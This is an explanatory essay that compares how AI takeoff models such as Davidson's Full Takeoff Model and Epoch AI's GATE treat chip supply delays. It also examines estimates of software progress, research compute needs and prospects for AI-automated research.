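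Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper, raised the opposite possibility in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thought GATE was better than earlier models at representing how money earned from automation pays for more fabs. But he could not tell whether AI in the model could change how fast fabs get built, either by automating the work or, at a more advanced stage, by replacing today's chip supply chain. Judging by the equations, it seems that it can't, at least directly. Both a_Q and χ are constants, so expansion is just as difficult when AI does 90% of all tasks as when it does 10%. If capable AI would speed up construction, GATE exaggerates the effect of slow supply in the final years. Greenblatt also ran the online version and found that its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his median expectation.

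Greenblatt also found no place in the model for research experiments, which he thinks use more of AI companies' compute than training or useful work. In GATE, software progress depends on research spending and not on chips, so a chip shortage doesn't affect it unless the planner shifts spending. The calculations above share this assumption, so their delays are probably too short.

Epoch AI also published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who thought the model would become a benchmark for its treatment of technological progress. He singled out the rule that software improves all chips while better hardware improves only new ones, which to his knowledge no earlier economic model had included. But he wrote that Epoch AI should explain why it chose its formulas, especially the one for capital adjustment costs. Fradkin went further in the podcast, saying that the compute part of the model made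 so many assumptions about functional form that he would have preferred a single elasticity linking investment to effective compute.

Golub's most practical suggestion was to study taxes, subsidies and other forces that push investment away from the planner's ideal, because they could have large effects on the timeline. The budget examples above suggest why, since at the default a_Q of 2, the stock grows at a net rate of 0.98 a year when spending is 20 times the stock's value and 0.21 when spending is twice its value. Varying a_Q over the range that Epoch AI considers plausible changes the growth rate less than this difference in spending does.

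## What does Davidson's takeoff model say about hardware delay?

In the Full Takeoff Model, better chip designs reach the market one year after engineers finish them, and the number of AI chips grows by about 22% a year once investors take AI seriously. The growth rate matters more than the delay. In the hand calculations below, raising the delay to its cautious value of two and a half years adds about four months to the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, while cutting chip growth to 10% a year adds about a year. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty about how much more compute the 100% system needs, which can change that time by more than a decade.

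### More chips

Davidson treats the effective compute of the largest training run as a product of four factors:

effective compute = chips in the world × share of them in the run × FLOP per chip × software efficiency.

Davidson calls the first factor global spending on FLOP, but he assumes that a dollar buys a fixed quantity of chips. Unlike GATE, his model therefore ignores the price increases that a rush to buy chips would cause. Spending grows only as fast as he thinks factories can expand, so its growth rate limits how fast the chip supply can grow.

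The rate rises at what Davidson calls "wake up", when governments, armies and technology companies realize that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. He thinks this will very likely happen before AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. From then on, he expects chip supply to be limited by production rather than by willingness to pay.

Davidson bases his figure of 22% on rough analogies in the *Takeoff speeds report*. TSMC's revenue had grown by 14% to 29% a year, depending on the period, and most countries' munitions output in the Second World War had grown by 20% to 45% a year. Davidson also found that fabs take two to five years to build. He supposed that the number of fabs could double in that time, which gives growth of 14% to 35% a year. All his growth rates are continuous. He lowered these ranges slightly and averaged their midpoints. He would be surprised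 if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%.

Davidson therefore uses fab construction time only as one of three analogies for the growth of chip numbers. As in GATE, the inference from construction time to speed of expansion is weak, and Davidson calls his assumption aggressive. If fabs took twice as long to build and he had halved the range for that analogy, his average would have fallen from 22% to 19%. That would add about three months, according to the hand calculation below.

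In Davidson's model, spending on chips stops growing when it reaches 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year. Davidson reasons that wages make up around 60% of output today and that AI doing the work of human brains might earn a similar share. He lowers this to 10% to account for other costs and for AI labour being cheaper. He adds that the model usually reaches full automation before spending hits this ceiling.

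A rough calculation gives the same result. Davidson put the AI chip market at about $20 billion in 2022 and cited forecasts that it would reach $300 billion by 2030. If wake-up came that year, eight years of 22% growth would take spending to about $1.7 trillion, less than 2% of world output. Raising the ceiling on that share from 10% to 30% would therefore not change the date of full automation, and only a ceiling below about 2% would delay it.

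The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run can rise much faster than the number of chips. Davidson sets a realistic maximum of about 10%, for example 30% of the world's compute for four months. He gives two rates for the share's growth toward that maximum, 110% a year in one passage and 75% in his summary of the estimates. A tenfold increase takes two years at the first rate and three at the second.

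### Better chips

Davidson models chip improvement with a standard economic account of research. Each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubles, the compute that a dollar buys doubles r times. It follows that

growth of FLOP per dollar = r × (this year's research spending / all research spending to date).

Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative research spending grew by 5.4% a year and the FLOP per dollar of graphics chips by 28%, so r, the ratio of the two growth rates, was about 5.2. Values for other periods range from 4.3 (2008 to 2018) to 7.1 (1970 to 2008). In the model, r falls towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

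After wake-up, annual research spending grows by 17% instead of roughly 5%. Davidson would be surprised by growth below 8% or above 35%. Spending is capped at 3% of world output, or about $2.5 trillion. The cap is about 35 times the $70 billion the semiconductor industry was spending, so reaching it at 17% growth would take about 20 years.

With r at 5.2 and cumulative spending growing by 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow by 88% a year, doubling about every nine months. But cumulative spending includes decades of past research, so it responds slowly to new spending. Under the formula, FLOP per dollar therefore grows by 26% a year at first, 44% after five years and 61% after ten. Davidson puts this lag at more than ten years, which is separate from the delay caused by building fabs and longer than it.

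Davidson worried that this part of the model was too cautious, because it raises the growth rate of research spending without allowing a one-off jump. In the hand calculation below, doubling the research budget overnight at wake-up, with 17% growth afterwards, brings full automation forward by about 16 months, four times as much as the longer adoption delay pushes it back.

Davidson was also unsure what to count as hardware research. A narrow definition would include only work on AI chip design, where spending started small and could rise quickly. A broad one would also include electronics and materials science, which long-run progress depends on. The model uses spending on all semiconductor research, and he thought this might make it underestimate progress in the short term and overestimate it later.

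### From finished design to working chip

The model's "hardware adoption delay" is the number of years between a chip's design and its commercial release. The aggressive value is zero, for the case where existing production lines can make improved designs immediately. The cautious value is 2.5 years, roughly the time needed to build a new fab. Davidson's best guess is one year.

A reader asked Davidson whether another parameter covered the time needed to manufacture hundreds of thousands of chips and assemble them into a supercomputer, and he replied that there wasn't one. In the model, though, manufacturers still take months or years after a new chip's release to make enough of them to supply a significant part of the world's compute. Davidson explained that the one-year delay was an average over improvements that need new fabs and improvements that don't. He also accepted that a sudden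 large advance could take longer, because the makers of chip-making machines might have to build factories too.

The second wait can be longer than the first. Suppose the number of chips grows by 22% a year and FLOP per chip by 26%. Even if a new design made up all chip sales from its release day, it would supply only 38% of the world's compute after one year and 62% after two, ignoring scrapped chips.

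The reader last asked whether longer delays would make hardware less important for the speed of takeoff, and Davidson agreed that they would raise the relative importance of software. An anonymous referee's report on his work, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, helps to explain why. Writing about delays in putting AI to work, the referee pointed out that growth can't accelerate without limit unless the time between an advance and its use shrinks towards zero.

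An adoption delay limits how fast chips can improve, even if AI speeds up their design. Suppose each generation of chips lets AI design the next in half the time, so that the designs take 12 months, then six, then three. Without an adoption delay, any number of generations fits into two years. If work on each new design can't begin until a year after the last one is finished, ten generations take about 12 years. Software improvement avoids this delay because a new algorithm can run on chips that are already installed.

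The example exaggerates the effect, because AI can keep designing with older chips while waiting for new ones. But it shows how a delay inside a feedback loop can postpone the result by several times the delay's own length. Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% to 100% automation takes five years, which leaves time for only a few rounds of the loop.

The table lists the hardware inputs. The slow and fast values for spending growth rates are the limits beyond which Davidson would be surprised. The slow and fast values for r are the lowest and highest historical estimates. Only the adoption delay row shows the online model's cautious and aggressive settings.

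| Input | Best guess | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of chip numbers after wake-up, per year | 22% | 10% | 40% |
| Ceiling on chip spending, share of world output | 10% | – | – |
| Growth of hardware research spending after wake-up, per year | 17% | 8% | 35% |
| Ceiling on hardware research, share of world output | 3% | – | – |
| Doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of research (r) | 5.2 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
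| Hardware adoption delay | 1 year | 2.5 years | 0 |

### Published results

The summary published by Open Philanthropy builds up the best-guess scenario in steps. The simple division gives eight years. Adding bottlenecks and complications to human investment, but leaving out AI's own contribution, raises this to about 12 years. The full model, which includes that contribution, gives five. The four-year increase from eight to 12 measures the combined delay from the bottlenecks and complications, not all of which is due to chips.

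Davidson also ran the model with randomly drawn inputs. Going from 20% to 100% automation took a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. Two things brought the median down from five years. Runs with a low training requirement can't have a large gap between the 20% and 100% systems, so the median gap fell from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which shortened the median time by about a year. Allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened it by roughly another year.

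Davidson adjusted the results of these runs by eye for factors the model leaves out, including delays in training and deploying AI. His personal median stayed at three years, but his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 to 20 years. He also adjusted for sudden breakthroughs, which have the opposite effect, so the delays alone may have added more time than the unchanged median suggests.

Epoch AI, which programmed the model and ran the simulations, describes the website's analysis of parameter importance as "superficial" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The referee objected that the sensitivity analysis changes one parameter at a time and leaves the others at their default values, which is misleading if a parameter's effect depends on the others. The referee asked for averages over many settings and for the effects of changing parameters in pairs.

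Davidson ranks the training requirement first among the inputs that are both important and uncertain, and the gap between the 20% and 100% systems second. Once the largest training run's share of chips stops growing, he expects runs to grow by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, each extra order of magnitude in the training requirement delays full automation by two and a half years, so the range he considers, 10^30 to 10^38 FLOP, makes a difference of 20 years. A higher requirement also tends to come with a larger gap.

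A smaller gap shortens the passage from 20% to 100% automation but, as the referee notes, makes full automation arrive later. If the requirement for full automation is fixed, a smaller gap means that AI becomes useful only near the end, so it has less time to speed up research. A change in chip supply after wake-up affects both results equally, so one that lengthens the passage by a year also delays full automation by a year.

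Assumptions about software can matter more than assumptions about hardware. Davidson assumes that software efficiency doubles 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research. His evidence from image recognition suggested 2.5 doublings, but he halved that figure because progress on a popular benchmark is probably faster than progress towards general AI. He reports that without the halving, full automation would come about three years earlier.

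### The same inputs by hand

Davidson's simple calculation can show the effect of each hardware input separately. The figures here are illustrations, not runs of the Full Takeoff Model. They assume that wake-up comes when AI can perform 20% of tasks and that the best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude remains. A larger share of the world's chips covers one order of magnitude, and chip numbers, chip quality and software, which improves by 31% a year, cover the other three. FLOP per dollar grows at 26% until the adoption delay ends, then speeds up as the research formula implies.

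The transition takes 7.7 years when every input is set to its best guess. The table shows how much that changes when one input is set to its slow or fast value instead.

| Input changed | Slow value | Fast value |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption delay (2.5 years or 0) | 4 months longer | 3 months shorter |
| Growth of chip numbers (10% or 40%) | 12 months longer | 14 months shorter |
| Growth of hardware research spending (8% or 35%) | 9 months longer | 15 months shorter |
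| Gap between 20% and 100% systems (8 or 1 orders of magnitude) | 7.9 years longer | 6.2 years shorter |

The adoption delay has little effect because it is a constant lag, so lengthening it only postpones the speed-up in chip quality improvements that follows wake-up. That speed-up is small at first anyway, because past research makes up so much of the total.

The referee's concern about combinations is minor here. Setting all three hardware inputs to their slow values lengthens the passage by 2.3 years, to ten years, while their separate effects add up to 2.1 years. Setting all three to their fast values shortens it by 2.3 years. Davidson's full range for hardware therefore changes the length of the passage by between four and five years, compared with 14 for the gap alone.

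The calculation leaves out AI's work on chips and software. In the full model, that work shortens the transition to full automation considerably, so slower chip growth has less time to add up. The full model also puts the adoption delay inside the feedback loop, where it can push back full automation further. The calculation's ranking of the inputs is probably more reliable than its estimate in months.

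### Kannegieter's case for later dates

Trent Kannegieter published a long response to Davidson's work. One of his arguments concerns how much a larger research effort speeds up progress. When twice as many people work on a problem, they duplicate some of each other's work and get in each other's way, so progress less than doubles. The model represents this with a "parallelization penalty", an exponent on annual research spending. At the best-guess value of 0.7, doubling the budget raises the useful research done that year by 62%. At 0.1, it raises it by only 7%. (Despite its name, a lower value of the parameter means a heavier penalty.)

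In *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, Kannegieter increased the penalty by lowering its parameter from 0.7 to 0.1. With the other best-guess settings unchanged, this delayed full automation by five years from the original date of 2040. A commenter replied that the same change added only two years on the aggressive settings and three on the commenter's own, and suggested claiming "a few years" instead. Kannegieter agreed that his headline should mention the best-guess settings. He noted that the aggressive scenario reaches full automation as early as 2027, which leaves less time for a delay to build up, and that the change adds more than five years on the cautious settings.

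The exchange supports the referee's complaint about tests that change one setting at a time, because the same change can delay the modeled date by two years or by more than five, depending on the other settings. A penalty that slows research acts like a cap on growth, so it causes a longer delay when the target is farther away.

It is less clear how much of the five years comes from hardware, because the penalty also applies to software research. Holding "all else equal" is also a problem. Davidson notes that past data fix the product of the exponent and r, so lowering the exponent requires raising r to match. If r stayed the same, an exponent of 0.1 would have chips improving by less than 4% a year at the start, when they were actually improving by about 25%.

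Kannegieter's point still matters if r is raised to fit the past. Annual growth in FLOP per dollar would reach 88%, but far later. Ten years after wake-up, it would be 51% with an exponent of 0.7 and 29% with an exponent of 0.1. In the hand calculation, this slower hardware progress alone adds seven or eight months to the passage from 20% to 100%. Kannegieter is right that money may not speed up chip research much, but on this estimate most of his five years must come from software, from the feedback between AI and research, or from leaving r unchanged.

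An exponent of 0.1 is also extreme, because it implies that a tenfold larger research budget would produce only a quarter more useful research.

### Inputs that events have overtaken

Davidson published these forecasts in 2023, using mostly data from 2022 or earlier. Across his random draws, the median year for the first system able to perform all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Ajeya Cotra's *Bio Anchors* report, from which he took his training requirements.

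Several of Davidson's starting values are now out of date. The largest training run he knew of used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while GATE starts from one of 5 × 10^25 at the beginning of 2025. He put the market for AI chips at $20 billion, while GATE uses $200 billion a year for spending on compute. The two categories don't match exactly, but he cited a forecast that the chip market would grow only fifteenfold by 2030.

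Growth rates have moved even further from Davidson's best guesses. For the first year after wake-up, his guesses for growth in the number and quality of chips add up to 48%, which would multiply the world's compute by 1.6, but the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. His 31% for software is also below the later estimates behind GATE, which correspond to about 53% to 92% a year. If compute kept tripling every year and software improved at GATE's initial rate of 70%, three orders of magnitude would take less than four years, compared with 7.7 in the hand calculation.

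The 22% figure could still be right as a long-run limit. Davidson suspected that AI chip production was growing fast by displacing other chips on existing production lines, which can't go on once most lines make AI chips. TSMC plans to raise capital spending by roughly a third in 2026, which is closer to his range for the whole industry than the tripling is.

One of Davidson's forecasts has held up fairly well. He expected that by 2030 developers could enlarge the biggest training run by only one to two orders of magnitude by taking a greater share of the world's chips. On GATE's figures for 2025, the largest run used about half a percent of the usable stock of chips, which leaves 1.3 orders of magnitude before his 10% limit. Epoch AI cites larger estimates of the world's AI hardware, which would leave a little over two.

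### Reaction and foresight

Investors in Davidson's model don't look ahead. Until wake-up they invest much as before, and afterward their spending grows at set rates even if a faster or slower pace would be more profitable. Davidson listed the missing profit motive among the significant weaknesses of his work and said Epoch AI was developing a model that included it. GATE's planner, by contrast, buys chips years before AI can earn the money back.

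The Full Takeoff Model therefore contains a response lag that baseline GATE lacks. If investors react late, factories and research budgets start expanding late, and no amount of later spending can speed up the chip supply.

Actual investors have not behaved as either Davidson's model or GATE assumes. They raised spending about tenfold within a few years of Davidson's data, and it is hard to argue that AI could readily perform a fifth of all cognitive work when they began. But they have put far less into AI than GATE's 20% of world output. If wake-up is already under way, part of the wait that Davidson placed between 20% and 100% automation will be over before AI reaches 20%, so his model overstates how much of the response lag remains.

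When Greenblatt compared GATE's results with earlier takeoff modelling, he couldn't tell which parameters accounted for the difference. The chip supply assumptions may contribute, but GATE's illustrations also span 8.3 orders of magnitude, while the hand calculation for Davidson's model spans only four. If Davidson's gap were eight orders of magnitude, the longer adoption delay would add seven months instead of four, and the slower growth of chip numbers would add about 1.6 years instead of one. Even then, the slow end of Davidson's range would add less delay than doubling GATE's adjustment timescale does when spending follows the stock.

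| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the lag | Fixed delay for better designs; set growth rate for chip numbers | Price that rises with the speed of expansion |
| Foresight | None: investors react after wake-up | Planner knows the future from the start |
| Time step | Less than a year, since results go down to 0.3 years | One year |
| Training requirement | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms (median) | 10^36.5 FLOP (default) |
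| Published shift | From 8 to 12 years between 20% and 100%, for all added frictions together | None for the adjustment cost |
| Illustrated shift | 4 months for an adoption delay of 2.5 years instead of 1; 12 months for chip growth of 10% instead of 22% | For an adjustment timescale of 4 years instead of 2: 4.4 years if spending follows the stock, 10 months if it doesn't |

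## Why do better algorithms and existing chips soften the delay?

In the response lag used earlier, the compute stock doubles each year for two years before it starts to triple. If software never improved, this lag would delay a distant target by about nine months. If software efficiency triples every year, the delay is a little over four months, and at the faster rates some researchers now estimate, it is two or three. Developers can also compensate for missing chips by giving the largest training run a larger share of existing ones. But software research uses chips too, and roughly accounting for this raises the delay to about seven months.

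### New software on old chips

In a simple example, a fleet starts with 100 chips. Each year, 30% of the fleet wears out and factories deliver another 100 chips. An algorithm that doubles efficiency lets the fleet do the work of 200 chips as soon as its owners install it. A chip design that doubles performance raises capacity only as the new chips arrive. After a year, the fleet has 70 old chips and 100 new ones, which together do the work of 270 old chips. With the old design it would have had 170, so the better design has raised capacity by 59%. After two years, the gain is 78%.

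If deliveries stop, the better chip design adds no compute, but the better algorithm still doubles the output of every existing chip. At GATE's rate of wear, a two-year halt would shrink the compute stock to 55% of its original size. Software that triples in efficiency each year would improve ninefold in that time, so effective compute would still grow about fivefold. With GATE's slower initial rate of software progress, effective compute would slightly more than double.

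GATE uses one number for software efficiency in both training and running a system, though the two may improve for different reasons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that running efficiency improves about threefold a year, but attributes most of it to distillation, in which a developer trains a small system on the outputs of a large one. Distillation lets existing chips serve more users, but it does less to bring the capability date forward, because somebody has to train the large system first.

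### Moving chips into the largest run

Suppose the largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI compute. Raising its share to 10% would give it ten times the compute without a new fab. When effective compute grows ninefold a year, that increase equals about twelve and a half months of growth. This works only once, because another tenfold increase would take every AI chip in the world.

Giving a run a larger share of the chip stock reduces the delay only if developers do it because chips are scarce. If they would have raised the share to 10% anyway, the date comes forward by the same amount with or without the shortage, and the delay doesn't change. The two-year response lag leaves the stock 2.25 times smaller than it would have been, so a run planned at 1% of the stock needs 2.25% to stay on schedule. If every chip arrives two years late, the run needs 9%. If a cap holds the stock's growth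 to 1.5 times a year instead of three, the required share doubles every year from 1% and passes 10% after 3.3 years. Reallocation can therefore make up for a one-off loss, but it can make up for a growth cap only temporarily.

A developer could take some of the chips from its own research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and to training that did not directly produce a public product. In principle, OpenAI could have made its final runs several times larger that year without buying more chips.

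Companies can also reassign chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems in-house had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share was probably tiny, but building a fab takes longer than six months. Companies can also reassign chips that serve paying customers, though this reduces the revenue that helps pay for new chips.

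Running compute can also replace some training. In GATE, using 100 times as much running compute per task makes up for a tenfold smaller training run. At that rate, a run that is 2.25 times too small needs about five times the usual compute per task. This can keep the capability date on schedule, but it hurts deployment because a given stock of chips completes only a fifth as many tasks. GATE's rate may be too high. Two parameters that Cunningham and colleagues use for AI researchers together imply that a tenfold larger training run is worth between about nine and 90 times as much running compute. At the low end, the smaller run would need only a little over double the usual compute per task.

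### How fast does software improve?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then fitted the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, using three generations of its LLaMA family. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

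Only 12 models determine k, and the estimate depends on which of them are used. The first two generations imply software gains of four to five times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20 times. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of one to 50 times.

Their results also allow a check on the algebra. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that about 0.3 of this would have happened with training compute held constant. Two years without growth in training compute would therefore leave capability about 0.5 units below its trend, which is 11 months of ordinary progress. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year for progress at constant compute gives a delay of two to 20 months.

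The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several levels of capability, the team finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and draws a line through them. The average of the slopes, weighted by judgement, is a 60-fold improvement a year between 2023 and 2025. The median slope is 16-fold. The team's overall forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from two-fold to 200-fold.

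*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists rates for individual capability levels that range from about two to 30,000 times a year. The averages are more stable than that range suggests, since dropping two models that a reader thought unrepresentative lowered the mean to 44 and left the median at 16.

A bigger problem is that MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that someone else has already achieved. These developers can often train on the earlier system's outputs, but the first AI able to do all human tasks will have no such predecessor. The figure is therefore more useful for estimating how soon cheaper versions would follow than for dating the first one.

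Anson Ho, lead author of the benchmark study, has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he puts total software progress in training at about ten times a year, with an 80% interval from two to 50. He has little confidence in the number. The estimates he collected have error bars ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year, none of them fully captures improvements made after the main training run, and developers may tune their systems to the benchmarks. One of his earlier papers also assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any time, which he now calls clearly false.

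The table puts these rates into the formula for the two-year response lag.

| Estimate | Software gain per year | Delay at the central estimate | Delay over the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, frontier models | 6× | 3.4 months | 2 to 9 months |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | 10× | 2.9 months | 2 to 5 months |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 20× | 2.4 months | 1.5 to 5 months |

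These figures are for targets that lie beyond the two-year wait, which at tenfold software growth means more than 400 times today's effective compute.

Raising software growth from threefold to tenfold brings the date of a distant target much closer, but it shortens the delay from the chip shortage by only a month and a half.

### Software gains that depend on scale

All these calculations, like GATE, treat a software improvement as equally valuable in small and large training runs. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, provides some evidence against this simplification. It found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training (the main stage of training) came from innovations that help more as compute increases. Innovations that help equally at every scale accounted for less than a tenth of the total.

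The biggest example is the switch from the LSTM, an older neural network design, to the transformer, which current language models use. According to figures Ho reproduces for Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Based on the two measured points, a training run 2.25 times smaller would get about 30% less benefit from the same switch. Chip shortages would then reduce software gains as well as raw compute, even if researchers made the same discoveries.

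None of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP, so the larger figure extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only while A is below T, so if T stops growing, capability cannot rise above T², however good the algorithms become. But they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their employers were buying more chips every year. In a long shortage, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on fewer chips.

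### Do researchers need more chips?

Researchers also use chips to test their ideas. If extra researchers can easily make up for a lack of chips, slow chip supply has little effect on software progress. If every idea needs a large experiment, software progress slows down along with hardware.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as chips. If it is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if it is below one, and the scarcer input limits the result. At zero, ten times as many researchers with the same number of chips would achieve nothing extra.

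Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate of 2.58 implies that chips and researchers are good substitutes.

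They then replaced the count of chips with the number of experiments a company can afford at close to the size of the largest training run. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because the largest runs have grown so much, yet companies have devoted a growing share of their spending to them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means researchers and large experiments are almost perfect complements.

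The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% going to experiments and other unreleased training, suggests a higher ratio, although the two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter. But Whitfill and Wu admit that the second version could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time, because their assumption holds the number of large experiments constant throughout the period.

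The first version is also less secure than they suggest. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every robustness test, but calculating compute prices differently lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. That is just below the dividing line of one, though the difference from one is not statistically significant.

The elasticity matters less for a temporary chip shortage than for the question Whitfill and Wu studied, which was what happens when AI supplies almost unlimited research labour. Suppose researchers and compute have equal weight in their formula, and a company has 2.25 times less compute than it planned. Its effective research effort falls by 30% if the elasticity is 2.58 and by 33% if it is one. The loss is much larger, at 56%, only when the inputs are nearly perfect complements.

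The version with large experiments calculates the number of experiments by dividing research compute by the compute in the largest training run, so a shortage that shrinks both equally leaves that number unchanged. Research in that version slows only if the company takes compute from experiments to protect its largest run. Starting from OpenAI's estimated split, giving half of the compute to the final run would make that run five times larger but reduce the number of frontier-sized experiments from nine to one. A developer who moves chips in this way meets today's target sooner but makes slower software progress later.

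### The delay when software follows hardware

The delay formula needs only one change to include this dependence. Let p be the percentage of software efficiency that a developer eventually loses when research compute is 1% smaller. The response lag then delays the target by

L × (h₁ − h₀) × (1 + p) / (h₁ + s) years.

The extra factor of 1 + p appears because a smaller stock of chips now reduces effective compute both directly and through worse software.

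In Cunningham and colleagues' model, p equals the return to research (the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs) multiplied by compute's share of research spending. They put the return at about one, because software efficiency and its main inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The share is harder to determine, but they cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing an AI model. If compute accounts for the remaining two-thirds of research spending, p is 0.67 and the response lag causes a delay of 7.4 months instead of 4.4.

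Faster software progress hardly shortens the delay in this case. If the same inputs produce a tenfold gain each year instead of a threefold one, the return to research must be about 2.1, and a chip shortage then slows software progress more. The table shows the delay for different rates of software progress and different shares of research spending on compute.

| Software gain per year | No research compute | Compute is half of research spending | Two-thirds | All |
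|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.4 months | 6.6 months | 7.4 months | 8.9 months |
| 10× | 2.9 months | 5.9 months | 6.9 months | 8.9 months |
| 60× | 1.9 months | 5.4 months | 6.5 months | 8.9 months |

In the last column, software does not reduce the delay. The two-thirds column is probably closer to the truth, but the share it uses is a rough estimate. Cunningham and colleagues stress that outsiders don't know how AI companies divide their research budgets.

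The full delay also takes time to build up, because a chip shortage doesn't undo research already done. For a target only a few years away, the delay is between the values in the first column and the relevant later column.

Dependence on chips lengthens the delay more when chip growth is capped. With software tripling each year, capping chip growth at 1.5 times a year delayed a target three orders of magnitude away by 1.4 years. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, the delay rises to about 3.5 years.

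### When AI does the research

The strongest argument that chip supply will stop mattering is that AI will take over software research. Better software would produce more capable AI researchers, who would improve the software further on the same chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if this loop can keep accelerating, hardware constraints are irrelevant to how quickly AI becomes extremely powerful. Even in that case, slow chip supply can delay the first AI able to do the research, but rapid progress after that would not require more chips.

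Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the acceleration sustains itself if one additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated the gain, but they also expect each point to raise productivity by more as AI improves.

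The threshold depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The 15% figure is based on threefold annual progress. With Ho's tenfold rate and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Eth and Davidson had already noted that the usual threefold figure was too conservative. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, agrees but adds that the same studies count gains from larger training runs as researchers' work, an error in the opposite direction. On balance, he now considers a software explosion less likely than before, but he doesn't rule it out.

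A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself does not change the length of the chip delay once the loop has taken full effect. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop multiplies the growth of effective compute and the loss from missing chips by the same factor, which is about 2.3 with a 9% gain per point. Full automation comes much sooner, but the response lag still delays it by the same number of months.

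There are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether a shortage of compute would stop a strong loop. Whitfill and Wu explain how more or better researchers might get by with fewer chips by choosing experiments more carefully and running them on a smaller scale. If researchers could reliably predict the result of a large run from one a thousandth of its size, they could do a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. But small experiments can mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

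Early evidence from AI agents favours the sceptics. METR, which measures AI capabilities, paid for agents to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. One small task is weak evidence about research in general, and the next generation of agents may do better.

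Existing models can't resolve the dispute. Potlogea and Ho say GATE can't produce a software explosion as people usually imagine it, because the model can raise software efficiency by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows by something like 1,000% in the same year. A more recent model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two benefits of better AI: more research from each unit of compute, and fewer tasks that only humans can do. But it leaves out the limits that training compute and experiments might impose, so it can't show whether slow chip supply would prevent the acceleration.

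### Where software stops helping

Software can't improve forever. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. Steps that don't improve also limit the overall gain. Suppose two steps of training each take half of the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and improving that step alone can't more than double overall efficiency.

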